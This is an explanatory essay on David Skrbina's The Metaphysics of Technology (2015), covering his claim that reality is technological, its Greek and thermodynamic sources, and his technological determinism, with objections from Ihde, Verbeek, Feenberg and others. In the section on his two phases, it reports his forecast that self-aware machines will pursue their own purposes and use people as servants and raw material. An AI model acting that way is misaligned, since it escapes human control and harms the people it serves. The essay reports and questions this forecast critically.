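# David Skrbina's The Metaphysics of Technology (2015): its claims and its reception

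## What is the book about, and why does Skrbina think technology needs a metaphysics?

*The Metaphysics of Technology* (Routledge, 2015) is a work of philosophy by David Skrbina about technology as a whole. He asks what technology ultimately is, why it seems to advance of its own accord, and what people should do about it. He defines technology much more broadly than most, counting every act of creation, whether by nature or by people, as technological. He concludes that reality itself is technological, a single process that he calls the "pantechnikon". He thinks human machines are a late and dangerous product of that process.

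Skrbina came to philosophy from mathematics. He took a master's degree in applied mathematics at the University of Michigan in the mid-1990s and a doctorate at the University of Bath in 2001. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall that his strongest influence was Henryk Skolimowski, a Polish philosopher at Michigan who worked on ecology, mind and the critique of technology. Skolimowski's contacts later led Skrbina to Bath. He taught at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus from 2003 to 2018, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022). Skrbina told the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu that the university had no course in the philosophy of technology when he arrived, so he created one. Its readings ran from the Greeks to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed people with mail bombs and wrote a manifesto against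 industrial society. Skrbina says he has never condoned the crimes. He wrote to Kaczynski in prison in late 2003 to ask about his current views, and they exchanged more than 120 letters.

### The two parts

The first part of Skrbina's book, "Metaphysis" (108 pages), is about what technology is. The second, "Praxis" (168 pages), is about what technology does in the world and how humanity can or should respond, according to the definition that Dave Seng (2016) quotes in his review for *Philosophy in Review*.

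Chapter 1, "Situating Technology", sets out the method. "Technê, Logos, Theos" discusses the Greek words behind "technology", which Seng describes Skrbina following through Heraclitus, Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics. The next chapter covers cause, teleology (the direction of a process toward an end) and transcendence. The one after that covers technology and cosmic evolution, which Skrbina summed up for Marshall as a growth of order from atoms to stars to life to tools. The last two chapters of the part discuss modern predecessors, first the Germans Friedrich Dessauer, Friedrich Juenger and Martin Heidegger, and then the German-American Albert Borgmann.

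Skrbina opens "Praxis" with two chapters on critics of technology, covering the classical ones in chapter 7 and those since 1900 in chapter 8. In chapter 9 he argues for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people choose. According to Seng, Skrbina uses chapter 10, "Replies and Refutations", to answer people who think that society shapes technology at least as much as technology shapes society. Chapter 11 consists of three case studies. The part ends with "Technology and Human Destiny", and the book closes with an epilogue.

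### The conflict of interest

Metaphysics is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and its fundamental nature. As Skrbina points out, Aristotle never used the word. He spoke of "first philosophy", the study of being as being and of the first causes that account for order and change in the physical world. An essence is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A triangle can be large or small, for example, but it must have three sides. A metaphysics of technology in the strong sense would therefore identify what a flint axe, a church organ and a payment app have in common besides the word "technology".

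Most philosophers of technology now avoid that question, and Skrbina begins with his explanation of why. The accepted way to think carefully about anything is to analyse it: take it apart, define the pieces, and test claims about them from an objective distance. Skrbina holds that this way of thinking is already technological. He mostly asserts this, but he later remarks that technology itself advances through attention to specifics, to structure and function, which suggests that analysts treat their object much as engineers treat a mechanism. Analysts of technology therefore share the habits of the thing they are examining, which Skrbina calls a "cognitive and epistemological conflict of interest" (epistemological means "to do with knowledge"). He believes they will reach a foregone conclusion that is wrong in every part: technology is a set of tools that people made for their own benefit,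 mostly benign, good or bad depending on the user, and "devoid of metaphysics".

Skrbina told Marshall that capital-T Technology disappears under analysis, leaving only a collection of small-t technologies, each harmless in itself. He offered two parallels. Science, when judged by scientific standards, appears to be the definition of rational thought. Consciousness, which is not obviously matter or energy, nearly disappears for philosophers who accept only matter and energy.

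His remedy is "synthetic metaphysics". He borrows the terms "analytic" and "synthetic" loosely from Kant, who used them to sort judgements by whether the predicate only spells out what is already in the subject or adds something to it. Skrbina applies them to styles of philosophy. In his account, analytic metaphysics deals in definitions and abstract concepts and breaks things up, while synthetic metaphysics deals with real things and tries to keep them whole. Because real things help and harm people and nature, synthetic metaphysics also includes judging them. Skrbina would have us ask of any phenomenon what it is, what it does, and how people ought to respond. He would keep analysis but subordinate it to a broader and more speculative framework, and says he wants a "nonanalytic analysis".

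Skrbina's method differs from its rival because he allows speculation and insists that description and evaluation belong together. The three questions alone do not distinguish it. He gave Hsu almost the same three as a definition of the philosophy of any topic, and an analytic philosopher could readily accept them.

### The case for studying particular technologies

Skrbina quotes one commentator who calls the whole topic "misguided" and says that philosophers left metaphysics behind deliberately and for good reasons.

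Don Ihde (1934–2024) was the American founder of postphenomenology, the study of how instruments and devices enter into people's perception and bodily action. He held that technology has no essence. Dimitri Ginev (2011) sets out his argument in a review of Ihde's *Heidegger's Technologies*. Heidegger thought that modern technology reveals everything in one way, as stock to draw on. Musical instruments do not fit that description, and Ihde doubted that an account of heavy industry could cover genetic or digital technologies either. He thought that searching for an essence forces a growing variety of things into a single scheme, and complained that with Heidegger every technology ended up with "exactly the same output or analysis".

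The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2005), in *What Things Do*, makes the same point with a microwave oven. Manufacturers first sold microwaves mainly to men, as gadgets, in shops that also stocked video recorders. Once that market was saturated, they moved the ovens in among the refrigerators, aimed them at women, and replaced the complicated controls with buttons showing a cup of soup. The machine did the same job, but the new controls implied that its users were incompetent. The microwave also made it easier to heat a ready-made meal for one, and so encouraged people to eat alone. Anyone who describes the oven simply as a product of "Technology" will miss all of this. Verbeek calls the older philosophers' questions "still pressing", but he thinks they looked for answers in the conditions that make technology possible when they should have looked at the things themselves.

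Borgmann is a less obvious opponent because he looks for a general pattern, which he calls the "device paradigm." Central heating, for example, supplies warmth without the skill and shared effort that a wood stove demands, and modern life fills up with such devices. But Borgmann wants reform, and Hans Achterhuis's edited collection *American Philosophy of Technology* (2001) groups him with Ihde among six thinkers who turned from grand schemes to concrete practices.

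Scholars call this change of direction the "empirical turn". In *Beyond the Empirical Turn*, Agostino Cera (2020) reports that Philip Brey, one of the turn's historians, explained it by saying that the older philosophy of technology was too negative, too abstract, and too ready to describe technology as unstoppable.

Skrbina defends a metaphysical approach by listing great speculative thinkers, from Pythagoras to Whitehead, and warning that philosophers neglect their approach at their own risk. He counts fewer than two dozen philosophical books on technology in twenty years and finds that they rarely touch on metaphysics. He also argues that a preference for studying particular devices is just what one would expect if technological thinking had taken over the subject, since technology "prefers" (his quotation marks) that people look at details. He told Marshall that even the claim that nothing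 is metaphysical is a metaphysical claim, so philosophers can only engage with metaphysics or ignore it.

As evidence of the conflict of interest, Skrbina told Marshall that philosophy has virtually no critics of technology today, "not one", and that the criticism from Borgmann, Ihde, Verbeek and Andrew Feenberg is so "mild, lukewarm" as to be almost worthless. He nevertheless gave Borgmann a chapter, whose title puts "Critical" in quotation marks.

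### Does the argument work?

Where a method comes from does not settle whether its results are true, and logicians call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. An X-ray machine can find a crack in a turbine blade even though engineers built both. A drug company's trial of its own drug may be accurate, though the company's interest gives outsiders a reason to check by going back to the data or repeating the trial. If Skrbina meant only that such an interest is a reason to check, he would have a fair point, since people who live by technology may well be slow to notice how it harms them. But he told Marshall that analysis will "necessarily" overlook any essence and any intrinsic danger, and a similarity between engineering and analysis is not enough to support such a strong claim.

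There are also counterexamples to Skrbina's claim that studying specific technologies must lead people to see technology as neutral. Verbeek studied a kitchen appliance closely and found that it defined its users and changed how families eat. Melvin Kranzberg, a historian whom Cera places in the empirical generation, made it his first law that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral".

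If the critics Skrbina names are too gentle, the analytic method is probably not the reason, because they are not analytic philosophers in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* puts Borgmann, Ihde and Verbeek in the "humanities" tradition and notes Heidegger's influence on all three. Analytic philosophers of technology study engineering practice in detail, whereas the humanities tradition has tended to treat technology as a "black box". Skolimowski, an early analytic philosopher of technology, argued in 1966 that science concerns what is and technology what is to be.

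Skrbina does use "analytic" in a wider sense, but this creates another problem. His description of the analytic approach for Marshall includes logical argument and an objective stance, but also the belief that only matter and energy exist and a habit of disparaging metaphysics. If analytic thinkers disparage metaphysics by definition, it follows that they will see none in technology, but we learn nothing about technology from that.

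The charge can be made just as easily in the other direction, though neither accusation shows who is right about microwaves. Verbeek says the classical philosophers of technology "prestructured" their analysis so that they were bound to discover alienation. Skrbina's method looks open to the same suspicion, because its practitioners set out to pass judgement and he recommends it on the grounds that their future depends on it.

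Whether Skrbina escapes his own charge depends on what "technological" means, and I do not think he can use the word consistently. If every act of creation is technological, as he says on the first page of the chapter, then writing a book of synthetic metaphysics is too, and no one can examine technology from outside it. If he means only the calculating habits of modern industrial society, an outside view may be possible, but he needs to show that analysis is one of those habits, and Aristotle used analysis long before industrial society existed. Skrbina partly concedes the difficulty when he quotes Heidegger's remark that reflection on technology must be both akin to its essence and different from it, and when he keeps analysis as a subordinate tool. But if analysis is trustworthy enough to use on technology at all, he cannot object to an opponent's work merely because it uses analysis.

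Cera makes a similar complaint without appealing to bias. He calls the empirical turn "ontophobic", afraid of questions about being, and argues that if technology as such is nothing, the philosophy of technology has lost its subject. He grants that the younger philosophers were right to drop the mystical side of Heidegger, but objects that they also dropped the general question of what technology is. This argument is a sounder basis for Skrbina's project than the charge of a conflict of interest, although it too has a gap, since historians of art have a subject whether or not all artworks share an essence.

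The argument that metaphysics is unavoidable has the same gap. Skrbina goes straight from "there's a metaphysics of everything" to the conclusion that technology has an essential nature, but the premise leaves that open. If metaphysics is unavoidable, then Ihde's statement that there are many technologies and no essence of technology is itself a respectable metaphysical position. Skrbina's own list of such positions, given to Marshall, includes pluralism, the view that reality consists of many kinds of thing. In chapter 1 Skrbina argues slightly differently, from the principles of nature without which the cosmos would be chaos, but a physicist can accept such principles and still doubt that they include one for technology in particular.

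The publisher describes the book more cautiously, saying that Skrbina seeks "not so much an essence of technology" as an analysis of the whole phenomenon. That weaker aim would withstand most of Ihde's objections, but it would not support the claim that all of reality is technological. For that claim, Skrbina needs a positive account of what technology is, which he draws from the Greeks and from physics.

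## How does the book argue that the whole universe is technological?

Skrbina starts from the two Greek words inside "technology". *Technê* ordinarily meant craft, such as the skill of a carpenter or a doctor, and *logos* meant word, reason or account. Skrbina gives both much wider meanings. He told Marshall that technê is any forming of something, even a rearrangement of existing parts, and that logos is an intelligent ordering principle of the cosmos. At the start of chapter 1, he argues that everything has its technê and its logos, which is why he calls reality itself technological. He uses the term "pantechnikon" for technê realizing logos throughout the universe.

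### The Greek sources

Heraclitus of Ephesus wrote around 500 BC that all things happen according to a logos that most people fail to grasp. He also described the cosmos as an ever-living fire that no god or man had made. Two centuries later the Stoics took up both ideas and added technê. They called nature a *pyr technikon*, a "creative" or craftsmanlike fire that produces things methodically. As Skrbina explained to Marshall, they identified this fire with *pneuma* (breath), a life force that pervades everything. Skrbina builds on the Stoic view that nature makes things as a craftsman does, but from the inside.

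Aristotle separated nature from craft. In his *Physics*, a natural thing has the source of its changes within itself, while a made thing gets its form from a maker. He remarked that if someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sprouted, it would grow into a tree, not another bed. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he connected technê with logos, defining technê as a capacity to make things with true reasoning, but he excluded from it whatever comes about by nature.

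Skrbina rejects the separation between human and natural creations, writing that people's creations only seem to be of a different order from nature's because people see them from a biased vantage point. According to one reviewer, Skrbina thinks Plato and Aristotle missed the pantechnikon because they did not live in a highly technological society and regarded technê as low-class craftsmen's work, unworthy of philosophy.

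This explanation is not convincing. Heraclitus lived before either of them, in a society with no more technology than theirs. Plato did not ignore technê. In the *Timaeus* a divine craftsman builds the cosmos, and the main speaker in the *Sophist* says that the things people call natural are products of divine technê, which is close to Skrbina's view. Aristotle had a reason for his view that had nothing to do with class: an acorn becomes an oak without anyone shaping it. He also thought that nature works toward ends, so a person can accept purpose in nature and still deny that nature is a kind of craft.

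The history of the word "technology" does little to support Skrbina's claim that technology is technê-logos "linguistically" as well as in its being. The Frailest Thing's *Techne, Logos, Technology, Technique* quotes the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski, who writes that Aristotle joined the two words only in the *Rhetoric*, apparently to mean the skilful use of words for everyday ends. Greek writers kept to that sense until the twelfth century. In the sixteenth century, the French scholar Peter Ramus used the Latin *technologia* for the principles that relate all the arts to one another. The modern sense, a description of how production works, appeared in the eighteenth century with writers such as Johann Beckmann.

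The word does not refer to a creative power of the cosmos in any of these uses. The ending "-logy" usually means an account or study of something, so technology is the study of the arts, much as geology is the study of the earth. The Stoics did join the *ideas* of technê and an ordering reason in their creative fire. But that makes the pantechnikon a Stoic doctrine, which Skrbina must defend on its merits because he cannot derive it from the word.

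### From the expanding universe to tools

Skrbina says he basically agrees with the Greeks but would restate their view in terms of energy, structure, order and complexity. The argument he gave Marshall begins with the expansion of the universe. The technology writer Kevin Kelly describes the same starting point in *The Cosmic Genesis of Technology*, a post on his blog, The Technium. At first everything was packed into a tiny spot at one uniform temperature, and coolness became possible only as the spot expanded.

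Matter and radiant energy then develop a difference in temperature, which Skrbina calls a thermal gradient. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015) dates this change to about 400,000 years after the big bang, when matter and radiation fell out of equilibrium. Once the two stop exchanging heat, expansion cools them at different rates. When distances in the universe double, the temperature of the radiation halves, but that of a thin gas falls to a quarter.

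Skrbina says that this gradient works like a giant heat engine. A heat engine turns some of the heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one into work, at most a fraction 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot). That fraction is zero in a universe at one temperature, so a heat engine could do no work there. Expansion keeps the sky cold, but gravity lights the stars by pulling gas together and heating it until nuclei fuse. The stars then shed their energy into the cold sky.

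Skrbina continues that matter and energy will organize into "dissipative structures" wherever energy is abundant. The term comes from the chemist Ilya Prigogine and means an ordered pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below can form a honeycomb of rolling cells, which vanish when the heat goes off. By this definition, stars and people are dissipative structures too. According to Chaisson, an adult takes in about 2,800 kilocalories a day as food and gives off the same amount of energy in a far less orderly form, as body heat.

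Skrbina lists the results in order: photons, atoms, stars, heavy elements, then planets, complex molecules and life. People come next, and they use the abundant energy on earth to make tools that also handle energy. He therefore calls manmade technology "merely the latest link in a very long cosmic chain".

Skrbina's "will" is too strong. Mercury receives more than six times as much sunlight per square metre as the earth does, yet nothing as organized as a weed grows there. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) more carefully notes that thermodynamics specifies what can happen, not what necessarily will.

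Skrbina gave Marshall no numbers, but Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes measuring the same ascent by energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system each second divided by the system's mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. His averages for other systems are much higher.

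| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 50 |

Per gram, an animal processes energy at about 20,000 times the Sun's rate. If this energy rate density measures complexity, it can be used to rank the links in Skrbina's chain, with industrial society near the top.

But some of Chaisson's other figures do not fit the chain. The Sun will reach about 2,000 near the end of its life, more than twice the average for plants, and a star of ten solar masses reaches 4,000 while it fuses oxygen. By this measure, both stars would be more complex than a typical plant, which few people would accept. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, objects that Chaisson never checks his measure against any of the more than forty others that scientists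 have proposed, and so treats it as its own standard. Solis, a physician, also points out that many of the figures count all the energy that passes through a system, including waste, so an efficient system can look simpler than a wasteful one.

Solis also objects, more importantly for Skrbina, that cars, aircraft and computer chips are not complex systems at all, because they do not organize themselves or need a continual flow of energy to hold together. A hammer left in a drawer for a century is still a hammer, whereas the oil's rolling cells disappear when the heat stops. Tools, the last link in Skrbina's chain, are therefore not dissipative structures like the others. Skrbina could answer that the real structure is the whole society, which burns fuel and would soon fall apart without it. That is reasonable, but it makes society the newest stage of cosmic evolution and tools only parts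 of it.

### Mind and purpose

A physicist could accept most of the argument so far without seeing any intelligence in a star, but Skrbina's definition of technology requires that intelligence. The first sentence of chapter 1 calls technology "mindful creation", and the next calls it the realization of thought. If technology requires mind and stars are products of technology, then mind must have been active before there were brains.

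The argument draws on panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind. Skrbina told Marshall that he holds a strong form of the view, in which every object and every collection of objects has a mind or some kind of experience. His main argument for it is that mind could not have come from matter that wholly lacked it. Otherwise, two parents with no experience must once have had a baby that experienced the world, which he thinks would be a miracle. He makes a similar point about the fertilized egg, asking whether experience begins at, say, 85,421 cells.

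Skrbina had already connected mind with energy in his doctoral thesis, *Participation, organization and mind* (2001). He argued that a continuous exchange of matter and energy leaves a common imprint on everything with a structure, from atoms to ecosystems. This imprint appears as mind in people and as "something analogous" in other things. In his later physical argument, the exchange that builds order is thus the same kind of process he had already identified with mind.

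Skrbina told Marshall that the universe is "naturalistically teleological; it strives for order". By "naturalistically" he seems to mean that this direction comes from within nature, not from an outside designer. The thesis contains a more human-centred version of this idea, in which the cosmos comes to know itself through people and Western science served "the larger interests of the universe".

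The argument from the egg is weak as it stands, because a property can arise gradually without having been there from the start. For example, nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. Panpsychists reply that experience is different from baldness, because there either is or isn't something it feels like to be a creature. This reply is serious, and philosophers still disagree about it.

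But even if panpsychism is true, that does not make the formation of a star mindful creation. Each hydrogen atom might have had some experience as gravity pulled the atoms together, without intending to form a star. Skrbina's logos requires an intelligence at the level of the whole process. This raises the combination problem, the problem of how small minds could combine into a large one, which he calls the most important objection to panpsychism. He thinks dynamical systems theory and field theory may offer a solution, and describes the problem as a call for details.

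Chaisson tells almost the same story as Skrbina about atoms, stars and life, but finds no purpose, plan or design in the data. Like Skrbina, he admires Heraclitus, but for saying that everything flows. They largely agree about the physical sequence but differ on whether it is striving, so the sequence alone cannot show that it is.

### Heidegger, Dessauer and Juenger

In his answers to Marshall, Skrbina credited Heidegger with much of his own position. He said Heidegger saw that technology is beyond human control, that it reveals something essential about what exists, and that the Greek ideas of technê and logos are highly relevant. Heidegger also saw, he said, that human creation is continuous with creation in nature, and that technology fundamentally concerns energy and power and is a significant danger to humanity.

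Several of Skrbina's six criticisms of Heidegger come from taking the continuity further than Heidegger did. Heidegger thought that modern technology broke with the past, because a windmill uses the wind as it comes while a power station makes nature deliver energy for storage. Skrbina denies that the break was fundamental. He also denies that technology belongs only to humans, since animals use tools, and he says that any account of technology must include mind, because technology has a mental side. He finds "Enframing", Heidegger's term for the essence of modern technology, too abstract and vague to be useful. He adds that no one can now overlook the environmental damage. He also thinks that any "saving power" must involve more than Heidegger's suggestions of making art and "watching over" technology.

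He was harsher about Heidegger's originality. He said that nearly all of Heidegger's central ideas on technology came from Friedrich Dessauer and Friedrich Juenger, and that Heidegger failed to acknowledge them. Dessauer, an engineer and X-ray researcher, argued in *Philosophie der Technik* (1927) that an inventor discovers a solution that in some sense already exists, so a working machine puts people in touch with a deeper reality. Juenger's *Die Perfektion der Technik* (1946) describes a mechanized system that spreads by consuming resources and people. Both books came out before Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954).

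Dessauer had already written about technology as a kind of revelation, and Juenger about energy, power and danger. The earlier dates and shared themes are consistent with borrowing but do not prove it, and "nearly all" leaves out Enframing, which is Heidegger's own idea and the one Skrbina finds least useful. Heidegger did acknowledge a debt to Friedrich Juenger's brother Ernst, whose book *The Worker* came out in 1932.

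### Does the conclusion follow?

Skrbina's argument for the pantechnical thesis can be set out like this:

1. Everything that comes to be does so through creation, which may only rearrange what already exists.
2. All creation is technê.
3. Everything that comes to be has an order, and this order is a kind of intelligence, or logos.
4. Technology is technê joined with logos.
5. Therefore everything that comes to be is technological, and reality as a whole is technological.

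Skrbina's argument needs more support where it moves from each thing to the whole universe. Each thing could have its own technê and logos without there being one universal process, just as every person has a mother but no one is the mother of everybody. The physics helps Skrbina here, because a common history of energy flow connects atoms, stars and living things.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that increasing order is a technological process, and this premise is largely a matter of definition. The publisher's summary of Skrbina's book says that increasing order is "itself defined as a technological process". But we cannot learn anything new about things just by defining a word to cover them. For example, if we defined a vehicle as anything that moves, clouds would be vehicles, but we would know nothing more about clouds.

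Some redefinitions are useful because they group things that share important features. When naturalists classed whales as mammals, they grouped them with other animals that have warm blood, lungs and milk. Skrbina's best candidate for a shared feature is the flow of energy through dissipative structures. But physicists can already describe that flow without calling it technology, so he needs to show what the new name adds.

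Greek had a more suitable word, *poiêsis*, which Plato uses in the *Symposium* for bringing anything into being. Heidegger quotes the passage in his essay on technology and counts nature's growth as *poiêsis* in the highest sense, because a flower opens by itself, while a silver chalice needs a smith. A reader could accept everything Skrbina says about the continuity between human and natural creation and conclude only that the universe is creative.

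The wide definition also makes it harder to say what is dangerous. If a forest is as technological as a power station, then the power station cannot be a threat simply because it is technological. Skrbina told Marshall that the danger arises when evolution builds higher layers of complexity through people and overwhelms them. This claim concerns one recent kind of technology, and it needs separate evidence.

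Finally, there is the claim about order itself. According to the reviewer, Skrbina holds that the striving for order is the dominant force in nature and that order prevails in the long run. The second law of thermodynamics points the other way. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and the law allows it to fall in one place only if it rises at least as much elsewhere:

Δ*S*(system) + Δ*S*(surroundings) ≥ 0

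The earth, for example, receives sunlight from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin and sends the energy back into space as infrared radiation at about 255 kelvin. The entropy that heat carries is proportional to its energy divided by its temperature, so the outgoing radiation carries roughly twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight. Forests and cities can grow more orderly because the planet exports so much disorder. Chaisson calls such systems "islands of order" in a "sea of disorder", and says that net entropy always rises.

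The physics therefore supports a more modest claim, that the most complex things in the universe have become more complex over some 14 billion years. It does not show that order prevails. The islands of order last only while an energy difference sustains them. The Sun will end as a white dwarf, which Chaisson puts at 0.002 on his scale, falling toward zero as it cools. If the universe as a whole is heading anywhere, it is toward disorder, and one could say with as much justification as Skrbina that it strives for disorder and uses stars, animals and factories to produce it.

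In The Technium's *Cosmic Origins of Extropy*, Kelly describes technology as the extension of an ancient force that "runs up in time while the universe runs down". He says this force increases freedom, possibilities and good, whereas Skrbina thinks its latest products are overwhelming us. Both men trace machines back to the big bang, so we cannot use that shared origin to decide which of them is right about the machines.

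## Does the book leave people any control over technology?

Skrbina told Marshall that people take part in the growth of technology but "don't control it in any ultimate sense". He also said they can oppose it, "at least for awhile", by taking apart what they have built. He needs the first claim to explain why technology is dangerous and the second to give his readers something to do about it.

### Ellul's autonomous technique

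The idea that people have lost control of technology is much older than Skrbina's book. He told Hsu that he came across it in the 1980s, when he read *The Technological Society* (1954; English translation 1964) by Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian.

Ellul defined "technique" as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that are as efficient as their period allows. The term covers production lines, propaganda campaigns and training schedules for athletes, as well as machines.

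Ellul wrote that technique "has become autonomous", a line Feenberg quotes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*. He meant that once people agree to judge methods by efficiency, efficiency determines which method they use. When surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody really decides whether it will become part of medicine. New methods also create problems that only further methods seem able to solve, as cars led to traffic lights, crash tests and exhaust filters. Thousands of people each make a small improvement, and no one directs the overall result. People who reject a method on moral grounds tend to lose to rivals who use it.

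The publisher's abstract for Skrbina's book says that Ellul argued "persuasively" that technology is "an autonomous force of nature" but neglected the metaphysics behind this claim. Skrbina supplies that metaphysics by describing the universe as a process of growing order, which would make the autonomy Ellul noticed one instance of a cosmic law.

This changes Ellul's theory more than the abstract suggests. Ellul thought technique was artificial and subordinated or destroyed the natural world, and he dated its dominance to roughly the eighteenth century. His explanation depends on what people value, so people who came to value something else might escape. In the foreword to the American edition, he wrote that recognizing necessity is the first act of freedom. Skrbina's explanation depends on physical laws, which don't change when people's values do.

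Skrbina subtitles his chapter on the classical critics "Glimpses of the Pantechnikon", so he apparently thinks they partly anticipated his own theory. Ellul belongs by date to the chapter on critics since 1900, and one reviewer names him, Borgmann and Feenberg among the main figures in the second part of the book. Feenberg himself groups Ellul with other critics, starting with the sociologist Max Weber, who feared that rational organization would shut people in an "iron cage". The group also includes Heidegger and Marshall McLuhan, who called people the "sex organs of the machine world". In Feenberg's account, these thinkers agree that tools are never neutral, because tools change how people live whatever they are used for.

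### Technology as a law of nature

According to the same reviewer, Skrbina's case for determinism begins with the fact that people are physical beings, subject to physical forces. In his account, technology is one of these forces. It drives evolution toward order, complexity and intelligence, is as constant as gravity, and does not depend on human action. Skrbina told Marshall that people "must" advance technology (the quotation marks are his) because the process is "written into the very structure of our being".

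*Dramatic Tensions* distinguishes how far people shape technology from how technology shapes what people do and perceive. A person could think that cars have transformed cities and also that voters could have chosen trams. Skrbina claims both that people have little control over technology and that technology strongly shapes them, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts in "Three Faces of Technological Determinism" (1994). On the norm-based account, technology seems to run by itself because people have let efficiency replace moral and political debate. On the unintended-consequences account, technology is out of control because nobody can foresee what inventions will do. On the nomological account (from *nomos*, Greek for law), the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future,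 and society has to adapt to it. Bimber thought only the nomological account should be called determinism.

Ellul's argument is mostly norm-based, while Skrbina's is nomological because it rests on a law of nature. Skrbina also draws on unintended consequences. He told Hsu that technological products tend to produce the opposite of what people want from them, so that safety becomes danger and "time-saving becomes time lost".

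But Skrbina also told Hsu that technology is only "semi-autonomous" at present and that "we also have a controlling role" in how it evolves, which no strict nomological determinist could say. He named governments and militaries as the main groups driving it forward. This view that people have some control is much weaker than his position about gravity, and probably more believable.

Skrbina's wide definition of technology causes a further difficulty, because his pantechnical thesis counts people as a kind of technology. The statement that technology determines society then means only that some parts of nature determine other parts, which most scientists would accept. It does not imply that *machines* determine society, which is the claim Ellul's readers worry about.

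### The two phases

The reviewer reports that Skrbina divides the history of human technology into two phases. The anthropogenic phase began when people learned to control fire and make simple tools, and lasted until about 1200, which Skrbina counts as the start of the Renaissance. Its tools served human purposes and helped societies flourish. In the autogenic phase, which has not fully arrived, technology will develop itself. Skrbina expects intelligent, self-aware computers, nanomachines and products of biotechnology to pursue their own purposes, using people as servants and raw material.

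A constant law can still produce separate phases. Gravity always pulls on a cloud of gas, but the cloud collapses into a star only if it is massive and cold enough. Skrbina would need to name a similar threshold for technology, and energy is his most likely candidate. He told Hsu that the system took on "a life of its own" once people gained access to energy sources that hunter-gatherers lacked, particularly since the Industrial Revolution. That puts the turning point more than five centuries after 1200. The years between, and perhaps the present, would then be a transition in which control passes from people to machines, which fits his word "semi-autonomous".

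Skrbina expected self-directing machines soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents speed up AI research. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers said an agent had helped generate key insights for a recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These findings support the part of Skrbina's forecast about technology developing itself, but they are not evidence for or against self-awareness, nanomachines or machines with purposes of their own, and people still choose the tasks.

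### Could technology have gone differently?

Supporters of the social construction of technology think that people are the main source of technical change. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who launched the approach in the 1980s, used the bicycle as an example. In the 1870s athletic young men loved the high-wheeler, with its enormous front wheel, because it was fast and daring. Women and older riders considered it dangerous. Manufacturers tried many designs for these different customers before low-wheeled "safety" bicycles won. John Dunlop introduced air-filled tyres in 1888 to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win races. The high-wheeler's riders thought it worked very well, though anyone who knows only the winning design will see it as a clumsy step toward the safety bicycle.

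Other scholars think that people and technology shape each other. The telephone changed social life, for example, but its users also changed what it was for. American telephone companies at first promoted it for business and discouraged customers from chatting on it. Customers chatted anyway, and by the late 1920s the companies were advertising it as a way to keep up with friends. The historian Thomas Hughes added that people can shape a young technology fairly easily, but a mature one, such as an electricity grid, has so many power stations, trained workers and investors behind it that it gains what he called "momentum". Hughes could therefore explain why the grid feels unstoppable without appealing to a law of the cosmos.

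According to the reviewer, Skrbina takes Feenberg as his representative of social construction. The choice is awkward because Feenberg accepts much of what Skrbina believes. Feenberg agrees that technology is not neutral and that modern people are in the grip of their own techniques. He also complains that the newer case studies have broken up the question of technology so far "as to deprive it of philosophical significance", which is close to Skrbina's complaint about small-t technologies.

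Unlike the determinists, Feenberg argues that technology has no single destiny. Cultural differences can enter the structure of machines, so different societies could have different kinds of modern technology. Elsewhere he gives the example of American steamboat boilers, which kept exploding. Engineers knew how to make them safer, but safer boilers cost more. In 1852, after thousands of deaths and injuries, Congress imposed stricter rules, and this political decision made safety part of what counted as a good boiler. Efficiency could not have settled the matter, because engineers have to know which losses to count before they can work out which design is most efficient.

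This is a good argument against Ellul as well as Skrbina. If "efficient" has no fixed meaning until people decide what matters, then comparing methods does not determine their choice. Ellul could reply that societies under competitive pressure keep making the same decision. They often do, but the boiler law shows that they don't always.

Feenberg's criticism of Heidegger and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applies to Skrbina too. Feenberg grants that all technical action must share some core traits, but he says these thinkers try to derive "a whole theory of history" from a few abstract properties. Skrbina's core trait, "creating order", is even more abstract than theirs, since it describes a snowflake as well as a steamboat.

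Skrbina's short answer to all of these rivals, as quoted by the reviewer, is that when people focus on the human role in technology, "we miss the larger metaphysical context". But a larger context does not cancel the causes within it. Gravity constrains every building, for example, but it cannot explain why one town has a mosque and another a cathedral.

The physics Skrbina uses in his own argument supports the same point. When a heated layer of fluid starts to turn over in long rolls, the heat and the depth of the layer largely determine how wide the rolls are, but tiny disturbances at the start determine which way a particular roll turns. Afterwards the pattern is hard to reverse. Prigogine stressed this sensitivity to chance. So even if energy flows always produced more order, the kind of order could depend on small events, including the decisions of a few people.

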